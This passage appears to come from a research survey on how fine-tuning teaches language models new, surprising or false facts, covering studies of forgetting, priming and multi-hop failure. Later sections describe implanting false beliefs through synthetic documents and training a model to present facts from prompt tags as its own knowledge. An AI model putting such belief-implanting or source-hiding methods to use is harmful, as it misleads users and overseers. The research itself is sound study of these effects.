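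After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts alone, PaLM 2-M failed on nearly half of the test questions it had previously answered reliably. In a preliminary test, replacing the answers to Unknown questions with expressions of uncertainty such as "I don't know" seemed to reduce the harm. All these results come from one model and short answers to simple questions.

### Wrong answers as forgetting

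Fine-tuning on new facts may lead a model to hallucinate by teaching it to guess, or by damaging its knowledge of old facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment with open models and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so they were measuring how well it retained old knowledge.

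When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, it learned the question format during the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts left out of training reached 93 per cent. As it began to learn the Unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

If learning new facts causes forgetting, preventing the model from learning them should also prevent the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained either only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

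| What they trained | New facts correct (%) | Left-out old facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, on known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Fine-tuning only the attention weights taught the model to answer in the required format. The model learned almost none of the new facts and retained the facts it already knew. This approach suits developers who want to change how a model responds without adding to its knowledge.

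For the second case, the researchers used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy, called the teacher. They then trained on known and Unknown facts together, with an additional penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions more than the new facts require. With λ = 1, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, to 91 per cent, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Methods that penalised changes in the weights left accuracy on old facts between 78 and 84 per cent.

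The benefit also appeared with more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. With ordinary training, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A second model, used to judge the quality of the responses, rated those from self-distillation as better slightly more often than those from ordinary training.

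To find out why learning new facts makes a model less accurate on old ones, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but with a million new places, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points when the names looked real and by at most 4 when they were random.

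Limited capacity doesn't easily explain this, because both sets contain the same number of facts. Nor does a general habit of guessing, because both sets give the model the same practice in answering. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. For example, training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also raises the score it gives "Greece" as the location of Milan.

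Their formula for this interference has the same form as the one for a single training step, in which an error multiplies a similarity:

change in an old place's score for a country = η × (push towards the new answer) × (overlap between the two places)

Here the overlap is the similarity between the activations for the two place names. To test it, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured each group's average similarity to real cities before training, then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

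| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The account correctly predicts the order of the effects but not their sizes. On this account, total interference depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old ones. If overlap is measured by the raw similarities between activations, a million random names should cause far more interference than 10,000 realistic ones, yet they caused less forgetting. Those similarities may be high even for unrelated words, in which case the true overlap for random names could be close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the account predicts the order.

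Random names also contain unusual characters, which mark the new places as a separate group and might help the model keep its answers about them apart from its other answers. The intermediate names contain some of these characters too, so the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from one based on similarity. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since most new facts concern people and places with ordinary names.

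These results need not conflict with the schema account, in which material that resembles existing knowledge causes less interference. Bergadena resembles known cities only in its name, and its country is arbitrary. Learning about it is more like learning about McClelland's swimming penguin, which also damaged older knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues' result for the seven other relations partly fits this account. Interference should be weaker between less similar questions, and the harm was smaller for those relations. But it didn't disappear, so a general habit of guessing may still contribute. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that "forgetting" may be too strong a word, because the model might still hold some of the facts it can no longer recall.

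### Half-known facts and the speed of learning

The SLiCK experiments show that models learn Unknown facts slowly, but those experiments compare these facts with ones that often need no learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) compares facts that the model initially got wrong, to test whether it learns a fact sooner if it had sometimes produced the right answer.

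Their facts came from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of medical signs and symptoms in which each term has a code. The code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 pairs of terms and codes for 20 epochs, using LoRA and five wordings of each question. Before training, they drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the pair.

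Some pairs were still unlearned when training stopped. Leaving them out, or treating them as learned in the last epoch, would have distorted the results, so the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. S(t) is the share of pairs still unlearned after t epochs. If the model learns 10 of 100 pairs in the first epoch and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, then S(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Pairs still unlearned at the end count among the remaining pairs up to that point, and the method requires no assumption about what would have happened later.

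The chance that the model learns a pair at a given time, if it hasn't done so already, is called the hazard. A Cox model estimates how several properties of a pair affect it:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the properties, and h₀(t) is the hazard when they are all zero. If a property has a hazard ratio of 2, it doubles the chance of learning at any moment.

The model gave the correct code for 2.8 per cent of the pairs before training and had learned 71.9 per cent by the end. On average, it took 2.9 epochs to learn a pair with latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs to learn one without. By epoch 20 it had learned 98.4 per cent of the pairs with latent knowledge and 69.7 per cent of those without. Among the pairs with latent knowledge, those that the model got right in at least 10 per cent of samples took 1.0 epoch on average, and the rest took 3.4.

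Latent knowledge had the highest hazard ratio in the Cox model, 2.72, compared with 2.42 for the number of diseases that specialists have linked to a term. These ratios don't establish that latent knowledge mattered most, because they are on different scales. The first compares having latent knowledge with not having it, while the second corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation in the number of linked diseases. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also found that the effects changed during training, so each ratio is an average over the 20 epochs.

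It is also doubtful how much latent knowledge explains. A model that produces the right code once in 50 samples gives it a probability of roughly 0.02, so training has less far to raise it. In the earlier toy calculation, an answer takes about 4.9/η to reach even odds from 0.02, against 14.8/η from one in a million. This head start alone would make learning three times as fast, and the measured difference was about four times. The match is only rough because a real code has several tokens, but the result largely confirms that answers with a higher starting probability are learned sooner, and it can be explained without any further benefit from prior knowledge.

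A stricter test would compare facts that have the same starting probability but differ in how much the model knows about their subjects. If the model learned the better-connected facts faster, related knowledge would be helping in some way other than by raising the starting probability. The effect of linked diseases hints at this, because it remained when the Cox model took latent knowledge into account. But the yes-or-no label for latent knowledge, based on 50 samples, will miss a code with a probability of 0.01 about 60 per cent of the time. The effect of linked diseases may therefore only reflect differences in starting probability that the label misses.

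Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained the model on 400 pairs from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for the functions of genes, and tested it on another 400 left out of training. The model initially got 379 of the left-out pairs wrong, and gave the right code for 22 of these (5.8 per cent) at some point in training. Nearly all of the 22 were among the roughly 40 pairs for which the model had latent knowledge. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 13.67, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 4.39 to 42.59.

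Codes are arbitrary numbers, so learning some of them gives the model little basis for working out others, and "generalisation" is a doubtful name for this result. Training probably made the model better at producing codes in general, which was enough to bring a few half-known ones to the top of the ranking. The count also includes any pair the model got right after at least one epoch, even if it got the pair wrong again later, so a half-known code near the top had 20 chances to reach it.

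Latent knowledge had no measurable protective effect on old facts. The model knew 43 of the Gene Ontology pairs before training but got 24 of them wrong at least once. Pairs in the training set had about a tenth of the hazard of being forgotten of those outside it. This agrees with the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found, and with McClelland and colleagues' view that retention depends on rehearsal. With only 43 pairs, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

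### Active and inert facts

Starting probability describes one fact at a time. Testing whether existing knowledge helps a model with facts it has never encountered requires varying, or at least measuring, how that knowledge is organised. Mehri and Schütze measured it in the experiment that assigns continents to animals in an imaginary novel.

They began with the untrained relation, from places to continents. To measure recall, they gave the model "Paris is located in" and checked whether "Europe" scored higher than the other continents. To measure linear readability, they took the activations at the word "Paris", reduced them to 16 numbers and trained a linear classifier to identify the continent. They scored the classifier on places it had not trained on and subtracted the score it would have got by always choosing the most common continent.

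They then fine-tuned the model on the sentences about the novel. Each place appeared 80 times in four wordings, and every model learned the trained places perfectly. They then used a fifth wording to ask about places left out of the training sentences, such as Munich, where the right answer is "crab".

Mehri and Schütze repeated this for 70 relations, from companies and their headquarters to towns and their population bands, with eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy on the left-out subjects. They also calculated partial correlations, which remove whatever a third quantity can predict. The controls were recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus.

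| Measure taken before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalisation, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for all four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts or events, hardly changed the result in the one model they tested.

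Recall predicts generalisation less well than the classifier does because a model can produce a correct answer in several ways. It might store the continents of Paris and Munich separately and look each one up when prompted, in which case correcting the answer for Paris would do little for Munich. The words "is located in" in the recall prompt also help the model produce the continent, while the sentences about the novel contain no such cue. The classifier reads the activations at "Paris", before the model has processed those words. If it succeeds, the continent is already available there in a form that European places share, so on the similarity account, a correction for one of them should generalise to the others.

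The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a model gave Munich the zebra, which stands for Asia, Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the classifier's top three answers for Munich, or among the model's own top three when asked for the continent. Of about 37,600 mistakes, they attributed 21.5 per cent to the classifier's top answers and 11.5 per cent to the model's own. When they shuffled each model's wrong answers, these shares fell to 8.8 and 7.3 per cent. The classifier therefore helps predict individual mistakes, though most matched neither list.

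However, no one changed how linearly readable a relation was, so something else could cause both the readability and the generalisation. Merullo and colleagues found that relations become more linear when their subjects and objects often appear together in pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subjects appear, but not for how often they appear with the objects.

The two measures are also similar by design. The classifier learns from some places how to sort others by continent, and during fine-tuning the model has to learn the same sorting from the same places, with animals as labels. A relation that is easy to sort for any reason should therefore score well on both. A nonlinear classifier could help test whether linearity matters. If it predicted generalisation equally well, the important property would be that similar places have similar activations. To test causation,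 a researcher could train a model to make one relation more linearly readable, without improving its recall, and see whether new facts built on that relation then generalise better.

### Facts the model can recall but not use

Munich's crab requires the model to extend a pattern, but using a fact can also mean combining it with another. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models on pairs of linked facts from a biomedical and an academic database. In one pair, the protein IGFBP3 is present in embryos, and the drug mecasermin acts on IGFBP3. After training on both facts, the model has to say which drug acts on a protein present in embryos, without writing out intermediate steps.

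Before training, models could answer at most about 6 per cent of the single-fact questions. After 50 epochs on 1,000 facts, six Qwen and Llama models answered more than 97 per cent of them, but only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that required combining facts. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the facts for one question at a time, it did better on the combined questions, but still learned to answer them later than it learned the facts. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B needed about 11 epochs to learn the facts. It learned to answer 32 per cent of the combined questions reliably, after an average of 17 epochs.

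The order of the network's layers might explain this. To answer, the model has to find IGFBP3 before it can look up the drug. If IGFBP3 becomes available only in the last layers, too few layers remain for the second step. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning often stores a new fact in layers where the model can recite it but can't use it for the next step. Once the model recites the fact correctly, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact to other layers.

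They tested this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one place in the network to another while it runs. They gave the model the question about embryos and saved its activations at the word "embryo" after, for example, layer 27. They then ran the question again, replaced the activations at the same word after layer 18 with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. The patch adds no outside information, since the saved activations come from the same model and question. If the answer changes from wrong to right, something the model needed was present but in the wrong layer.

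For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on the combined biomedical questions rose from 11.4 to 54.2 per cent. Most of the successful patches moved activations into the middle layers, from either earlier or later ones. Patches into the last layers never helped. Which patches worked also changed during training. Of the Qwen2.5-7B runs that eventually answered correctly, 63 per cent could already do so with a patch when the model learned the facts, but only 5 per cent could without one.

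However, the 54.2 per cent figure is an upper limit. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 combinations of source and target layer, and the researchers counted a question as recovered if any combination produced the right answer. With so many attempts, some successes will be luck. As a control, the researchers inserted activations from an unrelated question, which recovered 18.4 per cent. But they inserted each activation only into the layer it came from, so the control had just 36 attempts per question. The advantage of using activations from the same question is therefore probably smaller than the figures suggest.

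Comparing positions gives better evidence. In about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had learned its facts but never answered the combined question, patching at the subject ("embryo" in the example) recovered 64 per cent of the answers, compared with 14 per cent for patching at a random word. The useful information is therefore mostly at the subject, as the explanation requires.

Even so, a successful patch doesn't prove that the fact was in the wrong layer. Moving activations from layer 27 to layer 18 also sends them through the layers in between a second time, so the model may benefit from the extra computation. Extra computation can't explain why patches from early layers work, because those patches skip some of the computation.

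Dai and colleagues also based a training method on their explanation. While the model learns the single facts, an extra loss makes its middle-layer activations at the subject more like those of a later layer. They chose the layers in advance and used no patching in the test, so the result does not depend on lucky attempts. Accuracy on combined questions rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, while two Llama models improved by about a fifth. All four models still recalled nearly all the single facts.

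The gain supports the general idea that how a fact is arranged across layers affects its use. It gives weaker support to the claim that facts must move from late layers to middle ones, because making certain layers more alike seems to help whichever one is pulled towards the other. In trial runs, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised accuracy from 10.2 to 15.9 per cent, and pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised it to 15.3 per cent.

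A simpler remedy is to have the model state one of the two facts before combining them, and this works better in larger models. When asked to reason in two steps, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 39 per cent of the combined questions instead of 12 per cent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 8 to 13 per cent.

All the facts in these combinations were new, so the experiment doesn't show whether prior knowledge would have made them easier to use. Dai and colleagues could test this by pairing each new fact with one the model learned in pretraining. If the model could combine a new fact with an old one but not with another new one, the difficulty would come from where fine-tuning stores facts. If it could do neither, it might be poor at combining facts without intermediate steps, however it learned them.

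## Fine-tuning on surprising and false claims

The unknown facts in the previous section were mostly unsurprising. If a model's training data never mentioned where Benedict is, the claim that it is in Hubbard County contradicts nothing the model encodes. Text that is very surprising, or that contradicts something the model already encodes, is a harder test of the strong claim about prior knowledge. If models learned only what fits their existing patterns, they should learn nothing usable from such text.

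### A surprising word in the wrong places

Sun and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts for a dataset called Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). The 110 texts for each keyword range from simple true statements, through exaggerations and falsehoods, to randomly shuffled words. One text, in which vermilion is the colour of joy, begins by claiming that hurricanes are a popular gathering place because they collect cold air in their centre.

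The researchers trained on each text separately, which took 1,320 runs for each model and setting. They started an ordinary training run, on instructions or on Wikipedia, and put the text in place of one of the eight examples in each batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Before and after, they measured the probability of the keyword at its place in the text, and after unrelated test prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". This gave them a memorisation score and a priming score:

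S_mem = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

S_prime = average over test prompts of [P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)]

In an invented example, training raises the probability of "vermilion" in the training text from 0.0001 to 0.5, giving a memorisation score of 5,000. Training also raises the word's probability after two test prompts, from 0.00001 to 0.002 after the first (a factor of 200) and from 0.001 to 0.003 after the second (a factor of 3). The priming score is the average of these two factors, 101.5. Even after the first prompt, the model would write "vermilion" only about once in 500 answers, so a high score doesn't have to mean frequent errors. Such errors did appear in practice, though. For example, one trained model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Priming was much weaker after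 prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

Sun and colleagues then looked for a property of the texts that would predict priming before any training. They tried eight, including length, readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The keyword's probability before training was the best predictor. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. They found the same pattern in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

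Both scores are ratios, so they depend on the keyword's starting probability. A keyword that starts at 0.00001 can rise by a factor of 100,000, while one that starts at 0.1 can rise only tenfold, so surprising texts can reach higher memorisation scores whether or not the model learns them better. The priming result avoids this problem when the texts compared have the same keyword. All 110 vermilion texts, for example, share the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities after them. The correlation also held within individual keywords, so differences in starting probability after the test prompts can't explain it.

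Even when the researchers presented a text only once every 20 batches, the relationship between surprise and priming was clear after three presentations. Training on two texts with different themes at once did not change how much priming each caused. When they put a text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship mostly disappeared, though it was still somewhat visible for a few keywords such as "electrician". The spill-over therefore comes mainly from weight changes.

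### Testing the cause, and reducing the effect

The toy calculation of a single training step predicted that surprising texts would cause more priming. If this were the whole explanation, priming should grow in step with memorisation. Sun and colleagues found that the two scores rose together over the first five updates in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism. The calculation also predicts that priming increases gradually with surprise, which gives no reason to expect a threshold at 0.001.

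The researchers tested whether surprise itself causes priming by rewriting texts to make the keyword less surprising. Their "stepping-stone" method adds intermediate descriptions that lead up to the keyword. For instance, a text might first mention a brilliant red pigment, which makes "vermilion" a fairly natural next word. They rewrote the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. The keyword's probability rose sharply, and the priming score fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts.

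Choosing the worst texts exaggerates such a result somewhat, since extreme scores usually fall a little when measured again. But the researchers also tried simple rewording and adding each text's logical consequences, and both reduced priming less than the stepping stones did. Extra wording alone therefore doesn't explain the full reduction. The rewritten texts also contain more explanation than the originals, so the experiment supports a causal role for keyword probability but doesn't fully isolate it.

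The other remedy changes the training instead of the text. To compress what a model has learned, researchers often keep only the largest changes to its weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the largest 15 per cent, both memorisation and priming remained. They then discarded the largest 8 per cent and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, the priming score fell by a median of 96 per cent, while memorisation was largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding only 4 per cent had a mild effect. Gemma and Llama also showed less priming with memorisation preserved.

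The two remedies together account for the 50 to 95 per cent reduction in priming that Sun and colleagues report. A model can therefore learn a surprising text without most of the priming, but these results don't establish whether it can use what it learned. The memorisation score measures the keyword's probability in the original text, which is the easiest of the tests described earlier. Discarding the largest weight changes might remove useful generalisation along with the priming.

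### Training a model to treat a false claim as true

Most of the Outlandish texts mention their odd claim once or twice. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning to try to make a false claim part of what a model treats as general knowledge. For each of 24 claims in their four grades of plausibility, they wrote a description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. In a separate run for each claim, they used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

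They compared it with two other methods. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and they used the most effective one. The other was AlphaEdit, which makes calculated changes to particular weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject.

Slocum and colleagues call their overall measure *belief depth*. They say a model believes a claim when it treats the claim as it treats facts from pretraining. Two of the measure's three parts, generality and robustness, roughly match the usable generalisation and robustness of the earlier sections. The tests for the cake claim include the oven code, the debate with a second model, and a task in which the model has to find the errors in a passage that recommends 450 °F.

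The third part is internal representation. The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from general-knowledge statements, half true and half false, then applied it to statements about the new claim. If the fine-tuning has worked, the probe should classify "450 °F" as true and "350 °F" as false. They counted a case as successful only if both classifications had switched.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks about as readily as models fine-tuned on synthetic documents, and they usually passed the probe test. But they often gave the claims up when challenged, while the fine-tuned models usually kept them. A claim can therefore affect a wide range of answers without being robust.

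Plausibility made the largest difference for the fine-tuned models.

| Grade of claim | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Strict probe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data end | Frequent, but the untrained model often agreed already | Mostly maintained | Probe could not separate any of these claims from true ones |
| Conceivable events before that date | Frequent | Mostly maintained | Probe could not separate three of the five claims |
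| Subtle technical falsehoods | Frequent | Mostly maintained | Probe separated them |
| Egregious falsehoods | Less frequent | Often weakened or abandoned | Probe separated them |

For the strict test, the researchers trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims together. They then trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using these claims and 20 others that the model had not trained on, and tested it each time on a claim they had left out. If the probe succeeds, some property distinguishes the implanted falsehoods, but that property might have nothing to do with truth. For example, the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on traces of that.

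The high scores for the mildest grade are often weak evidence of learning. Many of the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false version, in which the event didn't happen, already seemed likely to the model before training. Slocum and colleagues also excluded answers that a second model judged ambiguous, so their scores cover only the answers that clearly favoured one side.

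### How much text a false claim needs

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models began to accept most claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000, they agreed with most of the subtle claims and the conceivable events when asked directly. More documents continued to strengthen the effect for egregious claims and on a harder test, in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds and picks the more likely one.

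The number of different documents also mattered more for egregious claims. In one comparison, the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same number of updates. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, agreement in open questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent. All the theoretical accounts predict that implausible claims are harder to learn, so these results are little help in choosing between them.

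Slocum and colleagues then tested how well they could predict success in advance. Before fine-tuning the model, they gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability of the option that matched the false claim. An S-shaped curve based on this number accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their measures (r² near 0.6). The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor.

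An r² of 0.6 is high for a single predictor, but it leaves 40 per cent of the variation unexplained and comes from only 24 claims. Part of the correlation also reflects how often the model agreed with each claim before fine-tuning. A model that already agrees with a claim 70 per cent of the time will probably agree often afterwards, even if fine-tuning had little effect. The same problem arose in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's results on half-known codes. Correlating the prior probability with the *change* in agreement would show more clearly whether plausible claims are easier to teach.

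### Using a law in one setting and rejecting it in another

Results can be uneven within a single model. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one model used that law to solve physics problems. It also changed its answers about the chance of finding planets around other stars, a fairly distant consequence of the law. But when the researchers gave it a passage asserting the law and asked what was false in it, the model correctly identified the law.

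The models may have recognised the false law when asked to find an error because the request implies that the passage contains one, and their weights still encode a great deal about the inverse square law. A physics problem contains no such hint, so the recent training has more influence on the answer. When the false claims were more plausible, models usually failed to find the error, perhaps because they had less contrary knowledge to draw on. A rational reader who had accepted the new law would not use it to solve problems and then reject it when asked to find an error, so the result counts against the Bayesian account as a description of what training does.

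Letting the model reason for longer did not usually restore its original answer. In tests on six claims, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, switched between the true and false answers in at most 10 per cent of its reasoning texts. It sometimes wrote that 350 °F is the usual advice for cakes but still answered 450 °F. When it did switch, it tended to move towards the truth on egregiously false claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. The researchers could lengthen the reasoning only to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model repeated itself. A model trained to check its own assumptions might behave differently.

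Across models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models agreed with the false claims at least as much as smaller ones. Larger models presumably have more knowledge that contradicts the claims, which might be expected to reduce agreement, but they may also generalise better from the same documents, which would increase it.

One experiment added a warning to the top of every training document, saying that the text was synthetic and had been planted to make language models believe something false. Some versions also listed the specific errors. The warnings reduced models' belief in only the egregious claims. Models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have learned almost nothing from these documents.

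One variation did prevent the model from learning the false claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer made the claims, presumably because it had learned to make them only when told to pretend. So labelling text as false may have little effect unless the label also gives the model a different reason for producing the text.

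### Contradictions and the loss of unrelated facts

Slocum and colleagues mainly tested what happened to the claim itself. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, examined how learning a contradiction affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They trained GPT-2 small, an early model with about 124 million parameters, on 2,000 simple facts, such as a person's mother tongue. They then taught it 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing it had learned, and it still correctly answered about 93 per cent of questions about the original 2,000.

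In the contradictory condition, the researchers then trained the model on statements that contradicted facts from the second set. For example, a model that had learned that someone's mother tongue was French might train on a sentence saying it was English. None of these statements concerned the original 2,000 facts. The table shows the results of training all the weights and of training only the 8,000 units with the largest gradients on the new statements.

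| Number of contradictory statements | All weights: original facts correct (%) | All weights: new statements learned (%) | 8,000 units: original facts correct (%) | 8,000 units: new statements learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 | 100 | 59.6 | 98.8 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 99.8 | 54.2 | 96.9 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 99.1 | 19.9 | 99.6 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the model learned the contradictions almost perfectly but lost most of the unrelated facts. Training only 8,000 units preserved more than half of those facts after 10 or 100 contradictions, but only about a fifth after 1,000 contradictions. Training all the weights took about twice as many epochs for contradictory statements as for new ones, which again suggests that models learn more slowly when a statement conflicts with what they already know.

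Clemente and colleagues also tried training only units that earlier training had used little. When the new facts contradicted nothing, this kept accuracy on the original facts above 98 per cent. With ten contradictory statements, training 8,000 such units preserved 90.9 per cent of the original facts, but mainly because the model learned only 2 per cent of the new statements.

Contradiction may not be the whole cause of the damage. When the researchers trained all the weights, ten contradictory statements did more damage than 1,000. If each contradiction harmed unrelated knowledge, more of them should have done more harm. Repeated training on a tiny set of sentences alone might disrupt a small model regardless of their content. Training on ten new facts that contradict nothing would test this, but the researchers used sets of 10 and 100 only for contradictions. The model in the contradictory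 condition had also gone through an extra stage of training since its last exposure to the original facts.

A comparison using LoRA is stronger evidence for this view. The models learned contradictory statements less well than new facts, but training on the contradictory statements still made them lose much more of their original knowledge. Extra epochs can't explain the difference, because the training settings were the same for both.

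*In Praise of Stubbornness* recommends detecting contradictions before training on them. A simple classifier that used GPT-2's activations and gradients sorted statements into familiar, new and contradictory with 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The statements were short and uniform in structure, so contradictions in ordinary prose are probably harder to detect.

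Clemente and colleagues repeated the comparison with two larger models, GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both also lost far more of the original facts after contradictory training. The researchers did not run the same test on any larger model, and they note that tracking 2,000 facts reveals less about a model that has learned many more. The models had also learned the tracked facts recently, and such facts may be easier to overwrite than those seen repeatedly in pretraining.

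Evidence from a different kind of training suggests that the damage is not always catastrophic. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 synthetic documents about a single false fact. These models did about as well as the original on tests of general knowledge, difficult science questions and school mathematics, but were worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Documents that treat invented details as real might teach a model to do the same elsewhere, which would be subtler spill-over than losing thousands of facts.

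Qwen3-8B is newer and larger than GPT-J. It was also trained on one false fact at a time, and on varied documents rather than the isolated sentences used for the GPT models. The damage in the GPT models may depend on any of these differences, so it is too early to conclude that contradictory training generally causes it.

### Making a model accept false facts from its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in tags before each document, and computed the loss only on the document. They also included some true claims, so that the model would not learn to associate the tags with falsehood, and ordinary instructions, so that it would behave normally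 when the tags were empty or irrelevant.

The test used facts that had not appeared in training. The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. An answer fails if it or the reasoning behind it begins "according to the provided facts". On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model and 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. The rise was roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in the number of training facts raised the belief rate by about the same amount.

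Despite its low score, the original model often went along with the fact in the tags but said where the fact came from. Training therefore changed how the model treated information in the tags, partly by removing this attribution, rather than adding the tested facts to its weights. Similarly, in Jang and colleagues' experiment with list requests, earlier training on some facts changed how a model could use others.

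On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the new model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except for facts about events after its training data ended. Slocum and colleagues classed such facts as the most plausible in their experiments, but here they were among the hardest. With no prior knowledge of an event, the model tended to attribute the information to the prompt. A claim can thus be easy to implant by training because it doesn't conflict with the model's existing knowledge, but the model may still have no reason to present the claim as its own knowledge.

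The facts were also less robust than those implanted separately. In one test, after a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it, the model maintained the fact less often than models trained on that fact alone. It again did worst on egregious and recent facts, maintaining them least often. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, facts supplied through ordinary prompting were even less robust.

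Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden signs of rejection using a Jacobian lens, which translates intermediate activations into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact in the tags, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more often than usual. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as with true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't simply concealing a judgement that the fact was false, though counting words might not detect every form of such a judgement.

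They also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not mentioning the tags. This raised the belief rate further, but the reward depended on nearly the same behaviour as the belief rate. The model could have improved its score by learning not to mention its source, without treating the fact any differently.

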